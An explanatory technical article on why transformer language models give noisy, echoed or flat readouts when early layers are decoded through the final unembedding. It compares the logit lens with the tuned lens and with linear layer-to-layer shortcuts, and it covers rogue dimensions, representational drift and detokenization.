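# Why early transformer layers give meaningless or empty readouts through the final unembedding

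## What comes out when an early layer is read through the final unembedding

A transformer language model passes its input through a stack of layers, then multiplies the internal state after the last layer by a matrix called the unembedding to get a score for every word or word fragment it can output. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the internal state of an earlier layer. Researchers use it to follow how a prediction develops from layer to layer. The later layers usually give sensible words, but the first layers often give unrelated words, a copy of the input, blanks, or a distribution in which no word stands out. Researchers explain these early readouts in different ways. The layer may not hold a prediction yet, or the method may be unable to decode what the layer holds, and which explanation is right affects what can be concluded from the output.

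### How a transformer gets from tokens to scores

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens and the model has 32 layers (Hu, 2026, *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*).

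Every layer computes updates and adds them to the vector at each token position. Attention, one part of the layer, brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector that collects all these additions is the hidden state, which much of the literature calls the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write it as a running sum:

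$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding and $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. Layers add to the embedding rather than overwrite it, although their additions can cancel parts of it.

Three operations turn the last hidden state into a prediction of the next token. The final normalization rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding, $W_U$, then produces one number per vocabulary token, the logit, which is higher the more closely the rescaled vector points in that token's direction. Finally, the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The hidden state at the word "Tower" starts as the embedding of "Tower" and has to end as a prediction of the token that follows.

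### The logit lens

Applied after layer $\ell$, the logit lens is

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{Norm}_f(h_\ell)\right)$$

where $\text{Norm}_f$ is the model's own final normalization. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it from the full model. The real output depends on $h_\ell$ plus all the updates that the remaining layers will add, and the logit lens sets those remaining updates to zero. After the last layer there are none left, so the lens reproduces the model's actual output exactly. The further down one goes, the more the formula leaves out.

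When the readout works, it is easy to interpret. In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, which uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, "France" is the top token and "Paris" is third when the hidden state at "Tower" is read out after layer 20.

The final unembedding can be applied at any layer because, as *The Latin Substrate* (2026) points out, all hidden states in a model have the same shape. In Llama-3.1-8B, any list of 4,096 numbers, even random ones, will produce 128,256 logits, and the softmax will turn them into probabilities with some token at the top. The output looks the same whether or not the vector holds anything the matrix can decode. During training, the unembedding only receives last-layer states, so nothing directly teaches it to decode earlier ones. For that reason, *The Latin Substrate*, which studies how models choose between writing systems, analyzes only the last ten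 layers and treats even those readouts as signs of what can be decoded, not as evidence of causes.

The final normalization scales every vector to a standard size, so even a short early-layer vector can produce large logits. The readout can therefore assign a high probability to a wrong token.

### The record from GPT-2 to current models

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens in 2020 after trying it on GPT-2. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the decoded distributions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer and often came close to it well before the last layer. nostalgebraist described a usual sequence: nonsense in some of the very first layers, then words of the right part of speech or register, then better candidates. Some of these stages were missing at some positions. After the fragment "aut" in a sentence about GPT-3, intermediate layers gave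 "oreceptor" before the model arrived at "oregressive". In the very first layers, plausible continuations that ignored the context were about as common as oddities such as "Garland".

After a single layer of GPT-2, the input token hardly ever appeared at the top of the list, although it often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands. This is surprising because GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning that the matrix that scores output tokens is the transpose of the one that encodes input tokens, which *VISIT* (2023) writes as $D = E^\top$. Decoding a hidden state before the first layer therefore returns, more or less, the input token.

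In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the logit lens on GPT-Neo, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI, and it extracted little of use. An extended version, which passes the hidden state through the model's last layer before decoding it, helped only partly. Even with this version, Belrose and colleagues found nothing interpretable before layer 21 when they ran GPT-Neo-2.7B on a passage from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

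Belrose and colleagues report a similar problem with BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In both, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, the logit lens gave the input token very high probability at many layers and positions. Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies a trained correction for each layer before the unembedding.

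Work on newer models also finds that readouts become readable late, though much of it tracks only a single token. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which investigates why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, traces the probability of the forbidden word through a 28-layer model. The curves stay near zero from layer 0 to layer 21 and separate only after that. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) counts a layer as correct when its top three tokens include the one the model finally ranks first. In Kimi-Audio, a model that takes speech as input, the score is zero until layer 19 and then climbs quickly towards 100%. Qwen2.5-Omni already reaches 40% in its middle layers on the same test. A zero on either measure means that the tracked token, whether the forbidden word or the final answer, is absent from the top of the readout. The tokens in its place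 could be noise or a reasonable alternative.

The layer at which readouts become legible varies with the model. Hu finds that the top tokens settle late in most of six open models, and *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) describes Llama's readouts as more interpretable from the middle layers onward. An explanation of early-layer failure also has to allow for cases where early readouts are correct. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) decodes a 12-layer GPT-2 and finds positions where an early layer already gives the right next word, such as "in" after "figure" or "of" after "field", and no later layer changes it. These are stock phrases, in which the current word nearly determines the next.

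### Kinds of bad readout

"Meaningless" covers several different outputs, which need not have the same cause.

In BLOOM and OPT-125M, early layers read out the input token itself. This input echo is usually wrong as a prediction, since text seldom repeats a word immediately, but it isn't arbitrary, because the hidden state began as that token's embedding. Tied embeddings make the echo easy to understand, but they aren't enough to cause it, because GPT-2 also has them and loses the echo after one layer.

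In other cases the top token is a very common one. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that the ten most frequent tokens, which in English text are mostly punctuation and words such as "the", dominate early-layer predictions. That result comes from the tuned lens. The plain logit lens tends to rank much rarer tokens first in the same layers, so the kind of bad output can depend on the decoder as well as the layer.

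When most people call early readouts gibberish, they mean rare, unrelated tokens, such as "Garland" in GPT-2. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) decoded hidden states from Huginn-3.5B while it answered simple arithmetic questions. At one block, the plain logit lens gave "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne" and "impulse" as the top five tokens. When they passed the same hidden state through the two extra transformer blocks that Huginn normally uses before its output, the top five were all digits. At another block, the logit lens gave digits, while the longer route gave "answer", "clarification" and "spa". Huginn runs four blocks in a loop, 16 times in these tests, so its blocks do not correspond neatly to the early and late layers of an ordinary transformer. The example still shows that a state with relevant content can produce a list of unrelated words.

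Some readouts contain no recognisable words. Lu and colleagues also record top tokens that were a space, a tab or the marks that open a block of code. Vocabularies contain many tokens like these. In each of the six models that Hu examined, at least 99 of the 100 tokens with the most close neighbours among the input embeddings contain no letter or digit. They are mainly brackets, semicolons and quotation marks fused with line breaks. Hu measured embeddings rather than early-layer readouts, so the finding shows how crowded that part of the vocabulary is but doesn't show that early states are close to those tokens. Vocabularies also contain the special tokens that *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes, which include padding markers, markers for unknown words, and numbered slots that developers reserve for later use. Many of these never occur in training text, but the unembedding has a row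 for each, so the lens ranks them with all the other tokens. Training pushes their scores down for last-layer states but puts no such pressure on the scores they would get from early states.

Finally, the distribution may be nearly flat. The usual measure is entropy,

$$H_\ell = -\sum_{v} p_\ell(v)\,\log p_\ell(v)$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. For a vocabulary the size of Llama-3.1-8B's the maximum is about 17 bits, at which point every token has a probability below a thousandth of a percent. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work by Wendler and colleagues for the usual profile, high in early layers with a sharp drop in later ones. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) finds the same in a fine-tuned 12-layer GPT-2 at positions where the model writes out its reasoning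 in words: entropy starts high and resolves by layers 8 to 9. It also has an instructive exception. At positions that use a method by the name of Coconut, which feeds a hidden state back into the model in place of a word, entropy is low at every layer, the first included. A plausible reason is that the input there is already a late-layer state, in roughly the form that the unembedding expects.

A flat distribution can also come from leaving out the final normalization, as several descriptions of the logit lens do, including those in the survey by Barez and colleagues and in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*. Applied as written, their formulas give any short vector small logits, and therefore a flat distribution, regardless of its direction. Entropy values computed with and without the normalization are therefore not comparable.

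A nearly flat distribution still has a top token, and many published charts show only that token in each cell, so "friendships" would look the same with 90% of the probability as with 0.01%. Two terms help distinguish such cases. A hallucinated readout is a specific token, sometimes with high probability, that has no evident relation to the context. An empty readout is a blank, special or undisplayable token, or a distribution with no more structure than chance. Input echoes and very common words are neither.

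A hallucinated readout is also different from hallucination in the ordinary sense, which is a fluent but false statement in a model's output. A hallucinated readout comes from applying a particular decoder to an intermediate state, and it can occur even when the model goes on to answer correctly. The two are easy to confuse because researchers use the logit lens to study both. *TriLens* (2026), for example, computes the entropy of logit-lens distributions at every layer, for the hidden state and separately for the attention and MLP updates, and uses the values to detect false answers rather than odd words in the early layers.

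### Three explanations

One explanation is that early layers encode information about the next token in a different form from the last layer, so an unembedding fitted to the last layer decodes it as noise.

Another explanation is that early layers are still computing what the input tokens mean in context, and a prediction of the next token forms only in later layers.

The early state may instead hold a crude prediction based on little more than how common each word is. Later layers would then replace it with words that fit the context.

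## The view that the unembedding misreads early layers

On the misreading view, an early hidden state already carries information about the next token, but in coordinates that the unembedding was not trained to decode. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a version of this view, describing an early hidden state as "not yet formatted for the output distribution" and adding that facts often emerge much earlier in the network than the logit lens indicates.

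The design of transformers gives some reason to expect this. Layers add to a shared running sum, and training adjusts all of them to reduce the same prediction error, so even an early update can help the final prediction. Belrose and colleagues tested this in Pythia 6.9B, an open research model from EleutherAI. At each layer they compared the update with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which prediction error rises fastest. In every layer the update pointed away from that direction at least 95% of the time. The tendency was slight. Cosine similarity, which runs from -1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, although random vectors with the same number of dimensions would give values far closer to zero.

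They also deleted layers one at a time. Deleting the first did serious damage, while deleting any other barely raised the error. If neighbouring layers used unrelated coordinates, deleting one would give the next an input it couldn't use. So the coordinates probably change only gradually after the first layer. Gradual changes can still add up over 30 layers, and training fits the unembedding only to the last layer's output.

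### What the logit lens leaves out

Let $u_\ell$ be the sum of all the updates that the layers after $\ell$ will add. The model's real logits and the logit lens then differ in one term:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{Norm}_f(h_\ell + u_\ell), \qquad \text{lens logits} = W_U\,\text{Norm}_f(h_\ell + 0)$$

Zero would be a fair stand-in for $u_\ell$ if the later updates were small, or if they pointed in no consistent direction. To see what happens otherwise, it helps to split them into three parts, as a linear regression of the later updates on the early state would do:

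$$u_\ell = b_\ell + M_\ell h_\ell + r_\ell$$

The vector $b_\ell$ is the same for every input. The term $M_\ell h_\ell$ is the part that a fixed matrix can compute from the early state. The remainder $r_\ell$ is everything else, including information that attention has not yet brought in from other positions. The final state is therefore $(I + M_\ell)h_\ell + b_\ell + r_\ell$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the logit lens keeps only $h_\ell$.

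On the misreading view, $b_\ell$ and $M_\ell h_\ell$ make up most of what is missing, so one fixed correction per layer will repair the readout. If $r_\ell$ is large, the model still has to do computation specific to the input, which no fixed correction can replace.

Some of the missing updates lower the logits of words that earlier layers predict. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the model predict "war". For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. A logit lens applied before layer 10 shows the repeated word because the head has not yet lowered its logit.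 Since this subtraction depends on which words are in the text, much of it belongs to $r_\ell$.

### A constant that the later layers always add

The simplest fault is a missing constant, $b_\ell$. Belrose and colleagues point out that the average of the later layers' updates may be far from zero, and that the network can then come to rely on this average as a constant. An early state lacks it, so it is unlike anything the unembedding received in training.

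A toy model with two-number hidden states, three tokens and no normalization shows how the unembedding can misread an early layer. The rows of its unembedding are (2, 0) for "Paris", (-2, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 3) for "]]", a fragment of code. If the early state is (1, 2), multiplying it by each row gives logits of 2, -2 and 6, and the softmax gives "]]" a probability of 98%. If the later layers then add (0, -2) to every state, the final state is (1, 0), the logits are 2, -2 and 0, and "Paris" has a probability of 87%.

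The first coordinate favoured Paris over Rome all along, but the direct readout gave high probability to a piece of code because the second coordinate held a value that later layers always cancel. Adding the constant before decoding corrects the readout without any further information about the input.

### The final normalization

The final normalization brings in a mismatch of its own. In the LayerNorm version it is

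$$\text{Norm}_f(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \text{mean}(h)}{\text{sd}(h)} + \beta$$

where $\text{mean}(h)$ and $\text{sd}(h)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own coordinates, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ hold one learned number for each coordinate. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. RMSNorm, the version in Llama models, drops the mean and $\beta$ and divides by the root mean square.

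The logit lens computes the divisor from the early state $h_\ell$ alone, whereas the full model computes it from the final state, $h_\ell + u_\ell$. If the final state has ten times the spread of the early one, the lens magnifies the early state's contribution to every logit tenfold. Two tokens whose logits should differ by 0.5, a probability ratio of 1.6 to 1, then differ by 5, a ratio of 148 to 1. This rescaling doesn't explain why the wrong token ranks first, because dividing a vector by a single number doesn't change the order of its contributions to the logits.

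The learned multipliers in $\gamma$ can change the order of the tokens. Training fits each multiplier to the values its coordinate takes in the last layer. If a coordinate is usually small there, its multiplier may be large to compensate. If the same coordinate is already large in an early layer, the multiplier inflates it further, which exaggerates its effect on the logit of every token whose unembedding row depends on it.

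### Rogue dimensions

A few coordinates can distort a readout more than all the others. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, introduced the term rogue dimensions for coordinates that lie far from zero and vary far more than the rest. They examined 12-layer versions of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose vectors each have 768 coordinates. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Dividing such a vector by its root mean square, as some normalizations do, would make the other coordinates about eight times smaller than they would be without the large one.

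These dimensions matter much more in some layers than in others. Timkey and van Schijndel computed the cosine similarity of many pairs of tokens, then recomputed it without the coordinates that contributed most. With three coordinates removed, the new similarities explained 99.6% of the variance in the original ones at GPT-2's embedding layer but only 23% at its last layer. The scale of the last layer thus depends heavily on a few coordinates that hardly matter at the embedding layer.

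The largest coordinates may not be the ones the model uses most. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers, measured how the output changed, and found that the coordinates that dominated similarity did not dominate the model's behaviour. But Belrose and colleagues cite work in which removing an outlier direction badly harmed a model. Either way, if the logit lens's decoding depends on whether a particular outlier is present, a layer without it can give poor predictions for that reason alone.

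*All Bark and No Bite* standardizes each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Similarities between word vectors then follow human judgments more closely, and the apparent decline in quality towards the last layers disappears. Standardizing applies a fixed correction to each coordinate separately, so it can undo shifts and stretches, but it can't help when information moves from one coordinate to another.

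### Representational drift

To test for such changes, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of hidden states in Pythia 12B. A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and which ones vary together. For two layers with matrices $A$ and $B$, they computed

$$\frac{\langle A, B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}$$

which treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists, so that overall size makes no difference. Two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. With those removed, similarity declines smoothly as the distance between layers grows. This is representational drift. The last layer often differs sharply even from the layers just before it, which is awkward for a method that decodes every layer by the standard of the last.

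In the toy model, correcting drift can take more than a constant correction. With the same three unembedding rows, an early layer might produce the state (0, 1) for a text about France and (0, -1) for a text about Italy, while the unembedding distinguishes Paris from Rome by the first coordinate, which is 0 in both states.

| Context | State decoded | Paris | Rome | "]]" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, direct readout | (0, 1) | 4.5% | 4.5% | 90.9% |
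| Italy, direct readout | (0, -1) | 48.8% | 48.8% | 2.4% |
| France, coordinates swapped | (1, 0) | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Italy, coordinates swapped | (-1, 0) | 1.6% | 86.7% | 11.7% |

The direct readout gives a piece of code in one case and a tie between the two cities in the other. No constant offset can help, because it would change the gap between Paris and Rome by the same amount in both contexts. Swapping the two coordinates recovers each city at 87%. The early states differ in what matters for the answer, but along an axis where the two cities score the same.

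Drift in the covariance is weaker evidence than the example may suggest, because the covariance changes both when a model moves the same information to new coordinates and when it discards some information and computes new information.

*Agentic Large Language Models* suggests another source of mismatch, which is that an early state may hold low-level information about position that is orthogonal (at right angles) to the unembedding. Information can seldom be exactly orthogonal to it. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has about 31 times as many unembedding rows as dimensions, and that many rows normally cover every direction to some extent. Nearly orthogonal information would barely affect any logit, so it would tend to flatten the readout rather than produce a wrong word. If the state held nothing else, a flat readout would be accurate.

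### Why the input token comes back

Before the first layer, the hidden state is the embedding $e_t$ of the input token $t$, plus a position vector in some models. If we ignore that vector and the normalization, the logit lens gives each vocabulary token $v$ the score $w_v \cdot e_t$, where $w_v$ is $v$'s row in the unembedding. The matrix $W_U W_E$, the product of the unembedding and the embedding, contains these scores for every pair of tokens.

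With tied embeddings, $w_v$ equals $e_v$. The input token's own score is then the square of its vector's length, $\|e_t\|^2$, and another token can beat it only if

$$\|e_v\|\cos\theta > \|e_t\|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. When embeddings are close to right angles, almost no token can satisfy this, and the readout is an input echo. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the angles in dozens of open models and found two groups. In one, embeddings of unrelated tokens are nearly orthogonal. In the other, they point in broadly similar directions, with average cosines typically between 0.1 and 0.9, and nearly all the models in that group have tied matrices. At a cosine of 0.9, a token needs a vector only about 11% longer to outrank the input. Tying therefore favours an echo at layer 0 without guaranteeing one.

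When the embedding and unembedding matrices are untied, a token's input and output vectors need not point in similar directions. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine between the two of 0.012 in an untied version of the open model OLMo-1B and -0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. These averages suggest that a readout at layer 0 does not typically favor the input token. In OLMo, the average rose to 0.440 after fitting the best rotation between the two matrices, and to 0.574 with the best unrestricted linear map. The two matrices therefore describe partly the same relations between words in different coordinates, and the misreading view supposes that early and late layers do too.

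An untied product can also help predict the next token instead of echoing the current one. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a set of notes on a 2021 paper from Anthropic, explains that a transformer with no layers computes only $W_U W_E$, and that the best it can learn is which token tends to follow which. Larger models keep this product as a direct path from input to output. With tied matrices the product is symmetric, so the direct path must score "York" after "New" exactly as it scores "New" after "York". English word order is not symmetric in this way, so a tied model has to correct for it in its layers.

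GPT-2 seems to do so at once. McDougall and colleagues treat the output of GPT-2 Small's first MLP, rather than the embedding itself, as the model's "effective embedding". This fits with how the input echo disappears after one layer of GPT-2. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the echo lasts through more than half the layers, the running sum probably keeps a large component along $e_t$ until later updates outweigh or cancel it. Input echo is the clearest case for the misreading view in one respect, because its cause is known and doesn't indicate how far the model has got with its prediction.

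### The tuned lens

The documentation of *Tuned Lens*, the software that accompanies the method, describes hidden states as "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer". An affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant, can undo all three. Belrose and colleagues fit one such map, which they call a translator, for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

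The vector $b_\ell$ replaces the zero in the logit lens with a learned estimate of what later layers usually add. The matrix $A_\ell$, which corresponds to $I + M_\ell$ in the earlier notation, changes the coordinates and can also shrink or enlarge rogue dimensions. In the first toy case, the right translator sets $A_\ell$ to the identity and $b_\ell$ to (0, -2). In the second, $A_\ell$ swaps the coordinates and $b_\ell$ is zero. The model then applies its own normalization and unembedding to the translated vector, which should look more like a last-layer state.

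To train the translators, Belrose and colleagues minimized the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's final distribution $p$ to the lens distribution $q$:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions agree and grows as $q$ gives too little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. They use the model's whole output distribution as the target, rather than the actual next word in the text, because a lens trained on the next word could learn to predict things that the model itself can't predict.

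The model's weights stay frozen during training, and each translator starts as the identity, so the starting point is the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators takes less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors. Belrose and colleagues also tried learning a new unembedding for each layer, but this needed considerably more training and often gave worse predictions.

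### What the 2023 measurements showed

Belrose and colleagues first measured bias. They averaged each vocabulary token's probability over a large body of text, once for the logit lens and once for the model's final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. At 4 bits, the lens typically gives a token about one sixteenth of the average probability that the model gives it. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ in size by a factor of about 75, are only 0.0068 bits apart. The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens.

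This is some of the best evidence for the misreading view. If an early layer held no information about the context, the best possible decoder would output the average frequency of each word, which has no bias on this measure. Missing information alone therefore can't account for a bias of 4 to 5 bits, so the logit lens must be systematically favouring the wrong tokens. The same reasoning limits what can be concluded from the tuned lens here, because a correction that output those same average frequencies for every input would also remove the bias.

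Belrose and colleagues also argue that when a chart shows a prediction changing through the layers, part of the change is the logit lens's decoding error shrinking. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction that an observer can predict in advance, since the agent could have adjusted them already. Logit-lens distributions do move predictably, away from the tokens that the lens overrates.

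The second measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a predictor gives to the actual next token. Lower perplexity is better and, unlike the bias measure, it depends on how well predictions fit the particular context. The tuned lens had lower perplexity at every depth in the Pythia models and in the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, and its results varied less between independently trained models. In BLOOM-560M, it did better whether or not the decoder included the model's last layer, so it corrects something that running the last layer does not.

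A third test used translators on layers other than their own. The transfer penalty is the rise in prediction loss when a translator trained for one layer decodes another. In Pythia 12B, the penalty was low for neighbouring layers and tended to be higher when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (the rank correlation between penalty and similarity was -0.78). Transfer was also worse from a layer with the outlier dimensions to a layer without them than in the opposite direction. These results link the drift in covariance to decoding errors, which the covariance matrices alone could not do.

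Translators also keep working after some changes to the model. Belrose and colleagues took a lens trained on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by further training LLaMA. On general text, the transferred lens diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than a lens trained on Vicuna did. On a set of conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. The translators therefore seem to capture stable features of the network that are not specific to one set of weights.

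### Linear shortcuts between layers

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, reached a similar method independently and by a simpler route. They collected pairs of hidden states from an early layer and a later one, and used ordinary linear regression to find the matrix that best turns the first into the second:

$$\min_A \sum \left\|A\,h_\ell - h_{\ell'}\right\|^2$$

The sum covers one random position in each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. The method has no offset and is fitted only to reproduce the later vector, without considering words or probabilities. The baseline passes the early state along unchanged, as the logit lens does.

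In the 48-layer GPT-2, Yom Din and colleagues found that the shortcut's top token in early layers matched the model's final top token for 28% to 45% of positions, and was among the model's final top ten for 62% to 82%. Up to layer 44, the shortcut's exact-match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than the direct readout's. These figures are surprisingly high for a model whose first layers were thought to hold no meaningful predictions, and GPT-2 is one of the models on which the logit lens works best.

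The contrast was sharper in BERT, which fills in a hidden word instead of continuing a text. In the first ten layers, the direct readout almost never agreed with the final output, while the shortcut agreed between 8% and 52% of the time, depending on the layer and on how many of the model's top choices counted as a match. For the test sentence "aldridge had shoulder surgery in", followed by a blank, the direct readout at layer 4 began with "fellowship", "employment" and "agreement", while the shortcut gave "time", "it" and "her". At layer 12, the direct readout gave "cyclist" and "emergencies", the shortcut gave the years 2006 to 2010, and the model's final answers were months. A human judge found that 85.4% of the shortcut's words fitted the sentence grammatically, against 52.8% for the direct readout, over 1,250 sets of five predictions from 50 sentences.

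Yom Din and colleagues also tested the shortcuts on a different kind of text from the one they had fitted them to. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the rate of exact matches fell by 8% in relative terms when they applied a Wikipedia shortcut to news, and by 5.5% when they did the reverse. In BERT, the rate barely changed in either direction. The researchers also used the shortcuts for early exit, where the model stops as soon as an intermediate prediction looks confident enough. At 95% agreement with the full model, the 24-layer GPT-2 could skip about 3.3 layers on average with the shortcut and 1.4 without it. The 24-layer BERT could skip 4.8 with it and 3.5 without it. The gain was modest, and GPT-2 still needed more than 20 of its 24 layers on average.

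Another experiment is relevant to the remainder $r_\ell$. Yom Din and colleagues replaced one type of component at a time with a linear approximation in all the later layers. Replacing attention did less harm than replacing the MLPs or the normalizations, even though only attention brings in information from other positions. They speculate that the early layers often complete most of the mixing between positions. If so, less of the prediction depends on information still to come from other positions than one might expect, and a correction that acts on a single hidden state has more of the relevant information available.

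The tuned lens is trained to match output probabilities, while the shortcut is trained to match vectors. Both improve early readouts, so the improvement probably doesn't come from one particular way of training. *Jump to Conclusions* does not explain why so much of the computation is close to linear, and all its data are in English.

### What a successful map may have added

Both methods show that a fixed map can predict later states or outputs from early states. The misreading view depends on a stronger claim, that the early state already contained the prediction.

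The two-city example fits two interpretations. The state (0, 1) might mean "Paris" in coordinates that the unembedding can't decode, so that swapping the coordinates translates it. Or it might mean only that the text is about France, so that the swap turns a country into its capital, a recall step the model would otherwise perform in a later layer. The numbers, including the 87%, are the same in both cases. A real translator has far more capacity to learn such steps. For the largest GPT-2, whose states have 1,600 coordinates, the translator's matrix alone has 2.56 million adjustable numbers.

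Training a lens to match the model's own output doesn't remove the difficulty. It discourages the lens from learning more than the full model has learned, but the full model includes the later layers. In the notation above, the term $M_\ell h_\ell$ mixes changes of coordinates with any simple computation those layers do, and a translator learns both together. Belrose and colleagues ran causal tests of whether the tuned lens depends on the same directions as the model, which provide evidence separate from its success at prediction.

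*Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) makes the distinction easier to see. It fits shortcuts that compress the hidden state to 1% of its size (16 numbers for a state of 1,600) and then expand it again. A change of coordinates would preserve all the information in the state, but this compression discards nearly all of it. To the extent that the shortcut predicts well, it does so by using a few features that forecast the later state.

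Even the best affine correction does not close the whole gap. Lopardo and colleagues report that at the input of OLMo-1B, a trained tuned lens still differs from the final output by about 7.0 bits in the untied version and 9.2 in the tied one. The input token alone gives little information about the next token, and no change of coordinates can add the missing context.

The mismatch hardly matters for some questions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses in a check on 100 prompts and found no sign of a significant effect on its results. The check was exploratory, with one training run per lens and only some of the layers covered. The effect was probably small because the study tracks only two answer tokens, one positive and one negative. A decoding error that raises an unrelated token such as "]]" changes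 the top of the ranking but not the comparison between the two answers.

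## The view that early layers have no prediction to read

In both earlier toy cases, the early state already differed between a text about France and a text about Italy, and the decoder only had to find the difference. In a third case, with the same unembedding rows, an early layer gives the state (0, 1) for both texts, and the direct readout gives "]]" a probability of 91% each time. A correction can remove the "]]" prediction, but it can't predict Paris for one text and Rome for the other, because any map, however complicated, gives the same output for the same input.

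A lens trained to match the final outputs would learn to output their average. If the two texts are equally common and the final layer gives the right city 86.7%, as before, that average is 44% for Paris, 44% for Rome and 12% for "]]". Adding the constant (0, -1.44) to the state produces these probabilities. The readout would then look sensible, with two capital cities at the top, although the state holds no information about which of them is right.

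Real models start in this position. In "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", the hidden state at "is" starts as the same embedding, and the country's name is at another token position. Until attention moves information about the country to "is", everything that will later favour Paris belongs to the remainder $r_\ell$, which no fixed correction can supply. After the first attention layer, the two states will seldom be identical, and the readout then depends on how much of the needed information has arrived and in what form.

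Attention can only bring in what earlier layers have computed at other positions. If a country's name spans several tokens, the model has to combine them before it can look up the capital, so the first layers have a lot to do before a prediction is possible.

### Joining pieces into words

Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The text that follows depends on the whole word, but "astern" by itself suggests something about ships. Researchers call the joining of such pieces detokenization. The term dates from 2022, when researchers found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which their tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian", according to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025).

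In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the hidden state at the last piece of a split word represents the whole word. They took words that are single tokens in Llama-2-7B, split them artificially ("cats" into "ca" and "ts"), and checked which vocabulary token that state most resembled. They compared the state with the input embeddings instead of the unembedding because they wanted to identify the current word, not the next one. Matches with the original word became common from layer 8 of 32, peaked at over 80% around layer 15, and then declined. In total, 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer. The decline may occur because the state starts to represent the next token, as Kaplan and colleagues suggest. If so, the state at the end of a split word mainly represents that word for much of the first half of the network.

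Most long or rare words have no single token to compare the hidden state with. For these, the researchers inserted the hidden state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word twice. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B wrote out the full word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state produced the full word.

Later answers depend on this early work. In one test, Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries in two and asked the model for their capitals. It answered correctly 88% of the time. When they removed the few MLP updates that carried the whole name, in about 5% of the layers, accuracy fell to 41%. Removing the same number of random updates lowered it only to 74%.

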